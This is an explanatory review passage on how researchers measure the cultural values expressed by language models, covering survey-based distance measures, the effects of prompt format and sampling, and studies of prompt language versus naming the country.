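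This didn't happen with every concept. The metaphors for success in India ranged from stepwells to hand-loomed cloth and musical training. The evidence that the United States is the model's default was also mixed. In 6 of 20 comparisons, the metaphors with no country named were significantly closer to the American ones than to another country's. In 2 they were closer to the other country's, and in 12 there was no clear difference. Chang and colleagues didn't collect metaphors from people, so we don't know how often an Indian writer would choose the clay pot, but one who asked this model for several metaphors for death would mostly get that one.

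## How a model's values are compared with a population's

To measure a model's cultural alignment, researchers choose survey questions that people in many countries have already answered, ask the model the same questions, convert its replies to numbers, and calculate how far they are from each country's results. The choices made at each step can change which country the model seems to resemble.

### Two early methods

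*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) placed OpenAI models on the Inglehart-Welzel map, whose axes run from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression values. The 2024 version in the journal PNAS Nexus covers five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o.

The researchers used the ten survey questions behind the map, on topics such as happiness, trust, God, abortion and national pride. In a typical prompt, they told the model that it was an average human being and asked it to rate its happiness from 1 to 4, replying only with a number. For every model except GPT-3, they repeated each question with ten descriptions of the respondent, including "a typical person" and "a world citizen". They set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0, so that the model nearly always gave its most likely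 answer.

To turn the answers into a point on the map, they first expressed each one as a number of standard deviations above or below the human average. They then combined the ten numbers using the weights that produce the map's two axes, and averaged the results over the ten descriptions. The cultural distance between a model and a country is the straight line between their points:

distance = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²)

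By default, GPT-4o's values were 0.20 from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's. When the prompt described someone born and living in a particular country, GPT-4o's average distance from the 107 countries and territories fell from 2.42 to 1.57. Its distance from Jordan fell to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose to 2.43. So GPT-4o was bad at predicting what Finns would answer, even though its default values were close to theirs.

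The average improvement may also overstate what GPT-4o had learned about individual countries. The model started near the self-expression edge of the map, so almost any move towards the middle would have brought it closer to most countries. A useful baseline would be the average distance from countries to a model that always gave the world average.

Each point on the map comes from a single answer to each question, although people in the same country answer differently from one another. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared the whole range of answers. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international polls. For each question, they compared the probability that an Anthropic model gave each option with the share of people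 in each country who chose it.

They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon distance. If P is the model's distribution, Q is the country's, and M is the average of the two, then:

JSD(P, Q) = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P log(P/M)

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum when they have no option in common. The similarity score is 1 minus this distance, averaged over all questions. By this measure, the model was closest to the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

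The score also depends on how evenly the model spreads its probability. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, but 41% of Americans, 49% of people in Turkey and 83% of Russians chose it. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will score badly against any divided population, even if that answer is the most popular.

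### Error, correlation and compression

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) uses three other measures. To illustrate them, suppose people in four countries answer a question on a scale from 1 to 10, and the national averages are 1, 2, 3 and 4. A model estimates these averages as 2.0, 2.4, 2.6 and 3.0.

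- The mean error is the average size of the model's mistakes, ignoring their direction. Here the mistakes are 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, so the mean error is 0.7.
- The correlation across societies measures how well the pattern of high and low estimates matches the survey. It is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a perfectly reversed one. Here it is 0.99.
- The compression ratio is the standard deviation of the model's estimates divided by the standard deviation of the survey averages. Here it is 0.36 / 1.12, or 0.32, so the model makes the countries look much more alike than they are.

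The table adds three more imaginary models.

| Model's estimates | Correlation | Mean error | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 2.4, 2.6, 3.0 | 0.99 | 0.7 | 0.32 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | undefined | 1 | 0 |

The first model has an excellent correlation but a poor compression ratio. The third has a perfect compression ratio but ranks the countries in reverse order. The second gets every difference between countries right but scores every country 2 points too high. Its mean error is therefore twice that of the last model, which gives all four countries the same score. Eriksson and colleagues report a constant error like the second model's separately, as a level offset.

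*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared ten models with 20 countries on six cultural dimensions. On almost every dimension, the models' scores for all the countries clustered near the middle of the scale. The researchers concluded that distance from the true value wasn't enough to measure alignment, so they combined it with a measure of how far a model's answers departed from the global average.

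Random noise in the survey averages makes countries look more different than they are, which lowers the compression ratio, while noise in the model's answers raises it. To correct for survey noise, Eriksson and colleagues split each country's respondents into two halves and counted only the differences between countries that appeared in both.

None of these three measures accounts for disagreement within a country. If half the population answers 1 and half answers 10, a model that alternates between 5 and 6 matches the average exactly, even though nobody gave either answer. The Jensen-Shannon distance would detect this difference, but it ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country answers 10, a model that always answers 9 is as far off by that measure as one that always answers 1.

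### How the method changes the result

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) put 143 questions adapted from the World Values Survey to four small open models. Some prompts asked for just a number, and others asked for step-by-step reasoning first. The models produced text both by greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next piece of text, and by sampling, which picks pieces at random but favors likelier ones. Sampled answers therefore vary from run to run.

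The table gives the mean squared difference between the models' answers in English and the average American answers, with all answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A lower number means the models' answers are closer to the American averages.

| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasoning first, greedy | Reasoning first, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
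| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

For comparison, the difference is 0.009 between the United States and the United Kingdom, and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. With reasoning and sampling, Mistral was about as close to Americans as some Western countries are to each other. With reasoning and greedy decoding, it was much further from them than Germany is from Iran. The ranking of the models also changed, with Qwen the closest of the four in the first column and the furthest in the next two.

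Libovický recommends reasoning with sampling because it resembles how people use chatbots and gave the best match with the surveys. The resemblance is a much better reason than the match, since picking the setting with the closest match would make any model look more aligned. The setting also didn't give the closest match in every case, as EuroLLM's answers were closer to Americans' when it sampled without reasoning.

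A model can match a population's average answer to each question without its answers correlating with each other as people's do. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated such correlations for every pair of questions, across respondents for people and across repeated conversations for models, and measured the distance between the sets of correlations. This self-correlation distance was between 0.64 and 0.95 for pairs of countries, but between about 1.1 and 2.1 for models and people. In the setting where Mistral's averages were closest to Americans', its self-correlation distance was 1.62, and its answers were more strongly correlated with each other than people's were. However, this comparison treats each conversation as a separate respondent, and there is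 no strong reason to expect one model's repeated answers to vary as a population's do.

Larger models are also sensitive to the format of a question. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the comparison.

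Khan and colleagues also asked the models to answer as people from each of those countries. With a prompt from an earlier study, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. With a prompt that included worked examples and was tuned on half of the human data, the figure was 1.94. They conclude that people from another country are a better guide to a population than a model is. That comparison puts the models at some disadvantage, because the models picked one option per question while the human figures were national averages. A single Nigerian's answers would probably also be further from Nigeria's averages than Brazil's averages are.

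Khan and colleagues also revisited a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. The original study made the model choose between saving people from two countries. GPT-4o chose "no preference" every time when Khan and colleagues added that option, but a ranking of countries reappeared when they removed it. They take this as a sign that the format created the preference. But a forced choice can also reveal a slight leaning that doesn't appear when the model has a neutral option, so the two results are compatible.

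Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated Tao and colleagues' procedure with 12 models, mostly small ones. Changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, as much as GPT-4o's average distance from a country in the original study. It moved Qwen 2.5 3B by no more than 0.11. For each model and question, they also calculated:

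noise-to-signal ratio = (variation across repeated runs + variation across wordings) / variation between models

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, which the paper counts as failures of the measurement. However, the denominator measures variation between models, not between countries. If all 12 models gave nearly the same answer, the ratio could be high even though their position relative to the countries was clear. A high ratio therefore shows only that the question can't reliably distinguish the models from each other.

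Some models had no position because they refused to answer. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model trained for Arabic, refused the one on national pride. These are among the questions that separate countries most clearly, so leaving them out could change the result.

### Safeguards, and what holds up

The simplest safeguard is to ask each question many times. Libovický found that a stable average required about 100 samples and a stable distribution required several hundred. Of the 25 earlier studies Libovický lists, ten used greedy decoding or a single sampled answer. How much repetition matters depends on the model. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, asked ten newer commercial models each question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time on 77% of the questions it answered, but DeepSeek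 V4 did so on only 15%.

Using several wordings helps show whether a result depends on one of them. Tao and colleagues saw no systematic pattern across their ten descriptions, but those descriptions were all very similar, and changing the tone had a much larger effect in Nguyen and Ahmad's study. Rewording a question can also add noise. AceGPT sometimes refused to answer how important God was, so Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" instead. That question was the noisiest of the ten, but only the fifth noisiest when they restored the survey's wording.

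Averaging over many runs and wordings can't remove a bias they all share. Response bias is the tendency to favor certain answers whatever the question. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites research in which response bias accounted for 9–16% of the variation in people's answers and 81–90% in models'. Reversing the scale for half the runs would cancel a preference for the first option, but not a preference for moderate answers.

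Open-ended tasks let the model answer without a list of options. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) notes that models' forced-choice answers can differ from what they write when unconstrained. Free text is closer to what users get from a model, since someone who asks for help with a family quarrel receives advice rather than a number from 1 to 10. However, someone has to judge which values the text expresses, and that judgment can be wrong too.

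Indirect tasks aren't necessarily more stable, either. Khan and colleagues had models compare job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to differ on cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism or long-term versus short-term focus. When the models had to give reasons before rating the letters, their preference shifted by 0.77 on the long-term dimension, on a scale from −1 to 1, but by only 0.015 on power distance (acceptance of hierarchy). Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their plans before running a test, so that they can't pick the format that gives the most striking result. They also recommend having others try to overturn the findings. They don't claim that cultural alignment is impossible to measure.

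The broad result on the map has held up fairly well. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place were in the self-expression half, including the Chinese ones, although all the prompts were in English. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) also found a cultural skew in open models, and for many countries, naming the country in the prompt moved the models' answers closer to it. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer as people in 234 occupations, and the answers mostly stayed in a Western-leaning part of the map. These studies are good evidence that models have a general lean under English prompts, but not that a model is closer to Finland than to the Netherlands.

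### Why a national average is a weak target

Wightman and colleagues compared their ten models with individuals instead of countries. They used 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey, from 29 European countries and Israel. They chose this survey partly because models have probably seen the World Values Survey's questions and published results in training. For each question, they calculated:

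alignment = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

They averaged this over the questions to give each person a score for each model. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in these scores, depending on the model, and the rest was between people in the same country. Fifteen personal characteristics, including education, income and religion, explained about as much as country did. Country and these characteristics together explained between 28% and 43%.

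Country still mattered more than any other single factor. Averaged over the models, Swedes scored 0.09 higher than Bulgarians, Protestants scored 0.05 higher than Muslims, and people living comfortably on their income scored 0.04 higher than those finding it very difficult. When the researchers reweighted the data so that every country had a similar mix of people, the differences between countries hardly changed.

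This is consistent with the World Values Survey finding that groups within a society differ much less from each other than societies do, because that finding compares group averages. The average answers of older and younger Swedes can be close even if individual Swedes disagree a great deal.

The choice of questions also matters. The full set included political topics such as climate change and gay rights. For most of the models, country explained a much smaller share on 21 questions about basic personal values, such as how much someone cares about tradition or adventure, than on the full set.

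The alignment score also favors answers in the middle of the scale, because they are never very far from anyone's. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tended to choose the middle and had the two highest overall scores. A model that rarely expresses a view could therefore appear well aligned with everyone.

A model that tries to match a national average can also end up stereotyping. When Durmus and colleagues asked how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74%. Only about 31% of Russians surveyed chose that answer, while 42% said it was acceptable.

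### Whether a question means the same thing everywhere

Comparing countries by their answers assumes that people in each country understand the question in the same way. Statisticians call this measurement invariance. As *Position* (2025), a paper on the use of human tests for AI, defines it:

P(answer | value, group) = P(answer | value)

Two people who hold a value equally strongly should be equally likely to give each answer, whatever group they belong to. But suppose the word for "trust" in one language suggests lending someone money, while in another it only suggests not being afraid of them. Speakers of the first language would report less trust even if they felt the same way about strangers.

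Evidence suggests that World Values Survey results aren't always comparable across countries. Wightman and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Alemán and Woods, who found that the survey's value scales weren't comparable outside the advanced post-industrial democracies. *GYROval* describes a similar result by Sokolov for the survey's index of emancipative values, which combines attitudes to autonomy, equality and free expression with views on personal choices such as abortion. Only the part about personal choices was comparable across countries. Welzel, who created the index, argues that strict invariance is too demanding a requirement, while Meuleman and colleagues reply that ignoring invariance distorts the conclusions. The European Social Survey's questions on personal values have done better in such checks.

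How much this matters depends on the researcher's goal. A model can predict how Jordanians would answer a question just by reproducing their answers, however they understood the question. But to say whose values a model's answers reflect, a researcher needs invariance to hold both between countries and between people and models. When an experiment changes the prompt language, a model might answer differently in Arabic and English only because the translation slightly changed the question's meaning.

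## Whether changing the prompt's language changes the values expressed

A user in Cairo can ask a model for advice in Arabic without mentioning Egypt. The model might still express views common among Arabic speakers, because they presumably wrote most of the Arabic text it trained on and it continues the prompt in a likely way. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) hypothesizes that a model's answers should match a population better when the prompt is in that population's own language than in a foreign one.

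On the rival view, a model can become fluent in a language without picking up its speakers' values. Developers do much of the later training in English, using example conversations and people's ratings, and the values a model acquires there may carry over into every language it writes. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) chose Danish and Dutch to test this in *Multilingual != Multicultural* because each is spoken mainly in one country. If a model's values come from the text it first learned from, a Danish prompt should bring out Danish values, but if they come from the later training, the answers should still look American.

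Studies also report different kinds of change. Suppose Egyptians average 9 on a survey question, Americans average 5, and a model answers 4 in English. If it answers 6 in Arabic, it has moved towards the Egyptians but is still closer to the Americans. If it answers 2, it has changed just as much, but away from the Egyptians. Some studies report only that answers change, some whether they move towards the right population, and some which population they end up closest to, so results that seem to conflict can all be true.

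### Early results from 2023 and 2024

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies*, gave ChatGPT 24 questions from a survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. The survey reduces a country's answers to six scores, such as individualism and power distance. They asked how an average person from China, Germany, Japan or Spain would answer, once in English and once in that country's language. They then correlated ChatGPT's six scores with the country's real ones.

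The correlation rose in all four cases: from −0.77 to 0.54 for China, −0.66 to 0.20 for Germany, −0.06 to 0.14 for Japan and 0.26 to 0.32 for Spain. But a correlation across only six points has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and the highest of the final values was 0.54.

Rewording the English prompt had a similar effect. When Cao and colleagues replaced "For an average Chinese" with "In the Chinese culture setting", the correlation for China rose from −0.77 to 0.32. ChatGPT gave the same answer in English and Chinese to 19 of the 24 questions, but gave the same answer under both English wordings to only 14. For Japan, language mattered more than wording. The English and Japanese answers matched on 10 questions, compared with 17 for the two English wordings. In English, for example, ChatGPT rated time for personal life as "of utmost importance" to the average Japanese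 person, but in Japanese it chose "of moderate importance".

Durmus and colleagues translated the GlobalOpinionQA questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, without naming a country, and had native speakers check the translations. The Anthropic model's answers stayed closest to those of the United States, Canada and some European countries. When asked in Turkish whether people should be able to call publicly for violent protests, the model answered that they should, whereas 57% of people in Turkey said the government should be able to prevent such calls. When the researchers asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, the model chose the majority view. It could predict Turkish opinion on this question, but didn't do so just because the prompt was in Turkish.

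AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the two languages more directly by putting 30 questions from the World Values Survey to four models in English and Arabic. Each prompt described a real respondent's region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. The researchers matched 303 Egyptian profiles with 303 American ones that were identical except for the region. They scored only the cases in which the matched Egyptian and American had given different answers, and gave partial credit for close answers. The table gives the results as percentages.

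| Model | Match with Egyptians, English prompt | Match with Egyptians, Arabic prompt | Match with Americans, English prompt | Match with Americans, Arabic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.08 | 50.15 | 65.95 | 63.77 |
| AceGPT 13B | 46.15 | 49.49 | 54.55 | 51.12 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 47.95 | 44.67 | 63.90 | 62.29 |
| mT0-XXL | 45.16 | 46.69 | 53.20 | 57.75 |

Only GPT-3.5 and AceGPT fit the hypothesis. Prompting them in Arabic moved their answers closer to the Egyptians' and further from the Americans'. LLaMA-2 matched both populations better in English, probably because its training included so little Arabic. mT0 matched both better in Arabic, but its match with the Americans improved three times as much as its match with the Egyptians. mT0 would have seemed to fit the hypothesis if the researchers had compared its answers only with the Egyptians'.

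The effects are also small compared with the gap between the two countries. Even in Arabic, GPT-3.5 matched the Americans about 14 points better than it matched the Egyptians. Each profile named a region, such as Cairo, so the prompt already revealed which country the person lived in. The 3-point gain from Arabic came on top of that information, and it might be larger or smaller if the prompt didn't reveal the country.

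### Danish, Dutch and Portuguese prompts

Rystrøm and colleagues told each model to imagine surveying a group of random people about a topic and to write down the replies. The prompts didn't mention a country. They also didn't ask for the model's own opinion, partly because models tend to agree with whatever a question proposes. GPT-3.5 labeled each reply as for or against. The researchers then correlated the share in favor of each topic with the share in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

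One study compared how well models scored on tests of a language with how close they were to its speakers' values. It covered three sizes of Google's Gemma model and three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. Gemma models that scored higher on the language tests were also closer to speakers' values in all four languages. For the OpenAI models, the regression coefficient was 0.11 in English, 0.09 in Portuguese, 0.01 in Danish and −0.19 in Dutch, and only the English and Dutch figures were statistically significant. OpenAI models with better Dutch were therefore less aligned with Dutch values, although with only three models, some other difference between them could easily explain the trend.

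The researchers also compared each model's answers with American values and with local ones. Five of the six models were closer to the American values in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. Neither hypothesis predicts this pattern, because Danish and Dutch prompts should have similar effects under both. Portuguese may have done better because Brazil produces so much text, but the study didn't test that.

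The strongest predictor of alignment was a model's self-consistency (coefficient 0.62), meaning how well its answers on the same topics correlated when the researchers repeated the questions. Repeated samples of people from the survey correlated at between 0.66 and 0.84, and the models were less consistent, especially outside English. Part of this finding is expected, since answers that vary at random can't correlate strongly with anything. A low alignment score in Danish may therefore reflect noisy answers rather than American values.

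Denmark, the Netherlands and the United States are also difficult countries to test with. Most pairs of countries in the study had correlations between 0.7 and 0.95, so their populations favor many of the same things. The highest alignment score for any model was only about 0.4, which makes it hard to tell which of several similar countries a model resembles. Even if a model prompted in Danish is closer to Americans than to Danes, it may still be closer to Danes than it was when prompted in English.

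### Psychological tests in English and Chinese

In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) used tests from cultural psychology instead of opinion surveys to compare OpenAI's GPT with ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, on two traits. The first is social orientation, which is more independent in people who put their own goals first and more interdependent in people who put relationships first. The second is cognitive style. Analytic thinkers concentrate on an object and apply formal rules, while holistic thinkers pay more attention to context. One test asks whether a person's behavior is due to their character or their situation, and holistic thinkers are more likely to choose the situation.

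Both models gave more interdependent and holistic answers in Chinese than in English. MIT Sloan (2025), the business school where Lu works, reports that the researchers collected 100 responses in each language for each measure. The shift matches differences psychologists have found between Chinese and American people, but its direction alone doesn't show how close the models came to a typical Chinese answer.

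The result may also depend on the particular questions. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, point out that most of the original tests had only 4 to 12 items. Repeating an item 100 times gives a precise answer for that item, but it can't show whether similar items would give the same result. They wrote longer tests of 30 to 60 items and gave them to eight models, including GPT-4.1, ERNIE 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They found no overall effect of prompt language in any of their four main experiments and concluded that the original results came from particular models and tasks.

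Their results are a little less negative than that. Of the 32 combinations of model and experiment, 7 showed a significant language effect, where chance alone would produce one or two. But the effects were scattered. Gemini, Claude and Grok showed none, while GPT, for example, was sensitive to language on attribution and on expectations about relationships, and DeepSeek only on the social-orientation questions. This looks more like quirks of particular models on particular questions than a general Chinese outlook that appears whenever the prompt is in Chinese.

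This is also not a close replication. Sun and Wang couldn't get the original items, so they wrote new ones, and they made the models give reasons for their answers. In the attribution experiment, they also told the models, in both languages, to answer as an average Chinese person. That could easily hide a language effect, because the models were meant to take a Chinese perspective even when prompted in English.

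### Twenty-seven countries and uneven gains

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, August 2026) is the broadest of these comparisons. It covers 27 countries where Chinese, Arabic, Spanish or English is a main language, and eight older open models, the largest of which are Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The prompts described groups of people by country and two other characteristics, such as age and education. Like Durmus and colleagues, the researchers compared each model's probabilities with the real group's answers.

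The Chinese, Arabic and Spanish questions came from the World Values Survey's official questionnaires. This is a strength because the models were given almost the same wording as the people they were supposed to imitate.

Prompting in the local language usually improved the match. Results improved modestly for Chinese and mostly improved for Arabic and Spanish, but the Llama 3 models did worse for Arabic-speaking countries and Qwen2.5 3B did worse for Spanish-speaking ones. The researchers describe the gains as fairly balanced across the three languages for four of the models. The other four improved mainly in some language groups, so their differences in accuracy between countries grew. With local-language prompts, the standard deviation of accuracy across countries was 2.3% of the mean for Mistral 7B and 10.4% for Qwen2.5 3B.

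In one case, changing the language reversed the model's answer. The survey asks people to choose between freedom and security. About 70% of Americans choose freedom, and 90% of Jordanians choose security. When Jian and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 72B in English to answer as people in Jordan, it gave freedom a probability of 100%. When the prompt was in Arabic, it gave security 79.2%. They picked Jordan because its answers differ sharply from American ones, so the typical effect is much smaller. But the example shows that an Arabic prompt can sometimes bring out a local majority view when naming the country in English doesn't.

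### Symptoms of depression

Asking how people describe an illness is a different kind of test, closer to cultural knowledge than to values. Clinical studies have found that depressed patients in Western countries tend to emphasize emotional symptoms, such as sadness, while many East Asian patients report more physical ones, such as fatigue. Sakai, An and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West*, tested whether models reproduce this difference. They told five models to answer as a person with depression from one of six countries and to choose one, three or five symptoms from a list of 14. Their measure was:

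alignment = physical share for Eastern personas − physical share for Western personas

The physical share is the proportion of chosen symptoms that are physical. The Eastern personas were Japanese, Chinese and Indian, and the Western personas were American, Canadian and Australian. A positive score matches the clinical pattern.

With two versions of the prompt, there were 30 settings. In English, only three clearly fitted the clinical findings. The researchers then gave the prompts for the Eastern personas in Japanese, Chinese and Hindi. Alignment rose in 15 of the 30 settings, and there was no significant effect overall (p = 0.90). But the effect varied by model. Alignment rose in every setting for a small DeepSeek model, a statistically significant result, and fell in every setting for GPT-4o.

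The DeepSeek result still needs a control. The prompts for the Western personas stayed in English, so a model that chose more physical symptoms whenever it worked in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi would show a rise in alignment even if it ignored the persona's country. A Japanese prompt about an American persona would show whether this had happened.

Most of the models also tended to choose the same symptom, and changing the persona made little difference. When they could choose only one, Llama, GPT-4o and Qwen strongly preferred fatigue, and DeepSeek preferred depressed mood. If a model nearly always gives the same answer, neither country nor language can have much effect.

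### Claude's conversations in 20 languages

All of these experiments use questions that researchers wrote. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examines Claude's responses to real users. Anthropic sampled 309,815 conversations in which a user gave Claude a subjective task, such as giving advice. The sample included about 5,000 conversations for each combination of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai.

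An automated tool that runs on Claude labeled each conversation for the presence or absence of 339 values in Claude's replies. The researchers then looked for values that tend to appear together and reduced them to four axes:

- Deference or caution: accommodating what the user wants, or guarding against possible harm.
- Warmth or rigor: encouraging the user, or emphasizing accuracy.
- Depth or brevity: explaining at length, or doing only what the user asked.
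- Candor or execution: being open about uncertainty, or producing a polished and confident result.

These axes account for only 15% of the variation in the values. The languages differed most on the axis between warmth and rigor, with Claude warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Claude was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. On the last axis, it leaned towards candor in Dutch and towards execution in Indonesian. Anthropic points out that Claude's feedback on a business plan could give a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker different impressions of how good the plan is.

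For a sense of scale, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.17 standard deviations towards warmth, and Opus 4.6 averaged 0.10 towards rigor. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation would be warmer than a random Opus 4.6 one about 58% of the time. Anthropic describes these differences between models as small relative to the variation between conversations. A user probably wouldn't notice such a difference from a single reply, but it could matter across millions of conversations.

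Anthropic controlled for each conversation's task and topic and for the values the user expressed. Without those controls, Claude might have seemed warmer in Hindi just because more Hindi speakers asked for emotional support. But conversations with the same labels can still be quite different. Requests for feedback on a business plan might come mainly from students in one language and from company owners in another, and Claude might reasonably be gentler with the students. Anthropic mentions age, profession and region as other influences it has yet to study.

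The labeling could also differ between languages. Some languages build politeness into their pronouns and verb forms. If Claude counts these as signs of warmth, it will find more warmth in those languages even when the advice is the same. Translating a fixed set of requests and sending them to the same model would remove the differences between users. Having native speakers rate the replies would test the labels.

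Anthropic's study shows that people who use Claude in different languages get replies that express somewhat different values. It doesn't compare the replies with what Hindi or Russian speakers value, so it can't show whether Claude is adapting to their values. Anthropic doesn't yet know the cause. It suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data, or that the data in some languages may contain more professional writing. It also leaves open how much of the variation is desirable, since a reply that is polite in one language may seem cold in another.

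### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how well the models know the languages. LLaMA-2 matched Egyptians less closely when prompted in Arabic, and small versions of newer models also did worse in some languages. But knowing a language well isn't enough. Local-language prompts lowered GPT-4o's alignment on the depression test, even though it handles Japanese and Chinese much better than the small DeepSeek model does.

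How much the prompt's language helps also depends on the country. A model with a general American lean is already fairly close to Danish opinion on many topics, so a Danish prompt can't improve the match very much. The same lean puts a model far from Jordanian opinion on freedom and security, which leaves much more room for an Arabic prompt to help. But a prompt in Arabic doesn't show whether the user is Jordanian or Moroccan. When the prompt also names the country, as in Jian and colleagues' study, the language isn't needed to identify the population, but it can still help the model recall what it has learned about that population.

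Question format affects how much a model's answers change with the prompt's language. A model's answer to a forced choice between freedom and security can flip when its preference shifts slightly. A rating on a seven-point scale, like most of those Sun and Wang used, is more likely to move by a point or not at all. In open conversation, a model can express the same opinion more warmly without changing its position on anything a survey asks about.

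The way agreement is measured can also create an apparent improvement. Jian and colleagues compared whole distributions of answers, which penalizes a model for putting too much probability on one answer. A model that spreads its probability more evenly in Arabic may therefore match Jordanians better without having learned anything about them. This can't explain the freedom and security example, where the preferred answer changed, but it could explain some of the smaller gains.

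A stronger test would compare the answers in each language with those of many populations. If Arabic prompts bring out Arab values, they should move a model's answers closer to those of people in Egypt and Jordan but not Sweden. Among the studies described here, AlKhamissi and colleagues come closest to this test, with two countries, and only two of their four models passed. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared one model's civic and moral judgments in several languages with survey data from many countries. The model's judgments varied meaningfully by language, but not in ways that reproduced the moral differences between the countries.

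## Prompt language compared with naming the country

A user in Delhi who wants advice about an arranged marriage can write in Hindi, write in English and mention being from India, or do both. If a model's advice changes when the prompt is in Hindi, the reason may simply be that Hindi suggests an Indian user. Saying so in English should then work just as well. Researchers use the term cultural prompting for telling a model which country or culture to answer for. To compare it with a change of language, they need a crossed design, in which the language of the prompt and the country label vary separately:

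| | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| English | "What should I do?" | "I am from India. What should I do?" |
| Hindi | The same question in Hindi | The same label and question in Hindi |

Comparing the two prompts that don't name a country shows the effect of language alone, and comparing the two that do shows whether language adds anything once the country is named. A researcher can measure the effect of naming the country by comparing prompts in the same language with and without the name.

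### Advice on personal dilemmas

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, used all four kinds of prompt. The study, from April 2026, has ten dilemmas. In one, a woman's husband and both families expect her to give up her career after marriage. In another, the user feels nothing for the person their family has chosen for them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice for users from ten countries, which produced 840 responses. Two other language models then scored each response from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). These are the average scores for the three models together:

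| | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.23 | 3.71 |
| Native language | 3.94 | 3.74 |

Naming the country in an English prompt lowered the score by 0.52, while changing the language without naming a country lowered it by 0.29. Once the prompt named the country, changing the language made almost no difference (0.03). This is what we would expect if the language mainly served as a weaker clue to the country. Hindi had by far the largest effect, with prompts that didn't name a country scoring 3.15, compared with 3.90 to 4.10 for the other seven foreign languages.

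The models differed in ways the averages don't show. With the country named in both cases, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the native language than in English (p = 0.017), while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist (p = 0.034). GPT-5.4's was 0.09 points more individualist, which wasn't statistically significant. Testing three models raises the chance of a false positive. The usual correction multiplies each p-value by three, giving about 0.05 for Claude and 0.10 for Gemini, so the opposite effects need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

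The two judges' scores correlated at only 0.575, so a single response's score is rather noisy. The judges may also rate the same advice as more collectivist in some languages than in English. That bias would affect Claude and Gemini alike, so it can't fully explain why they moved in opposite directions.

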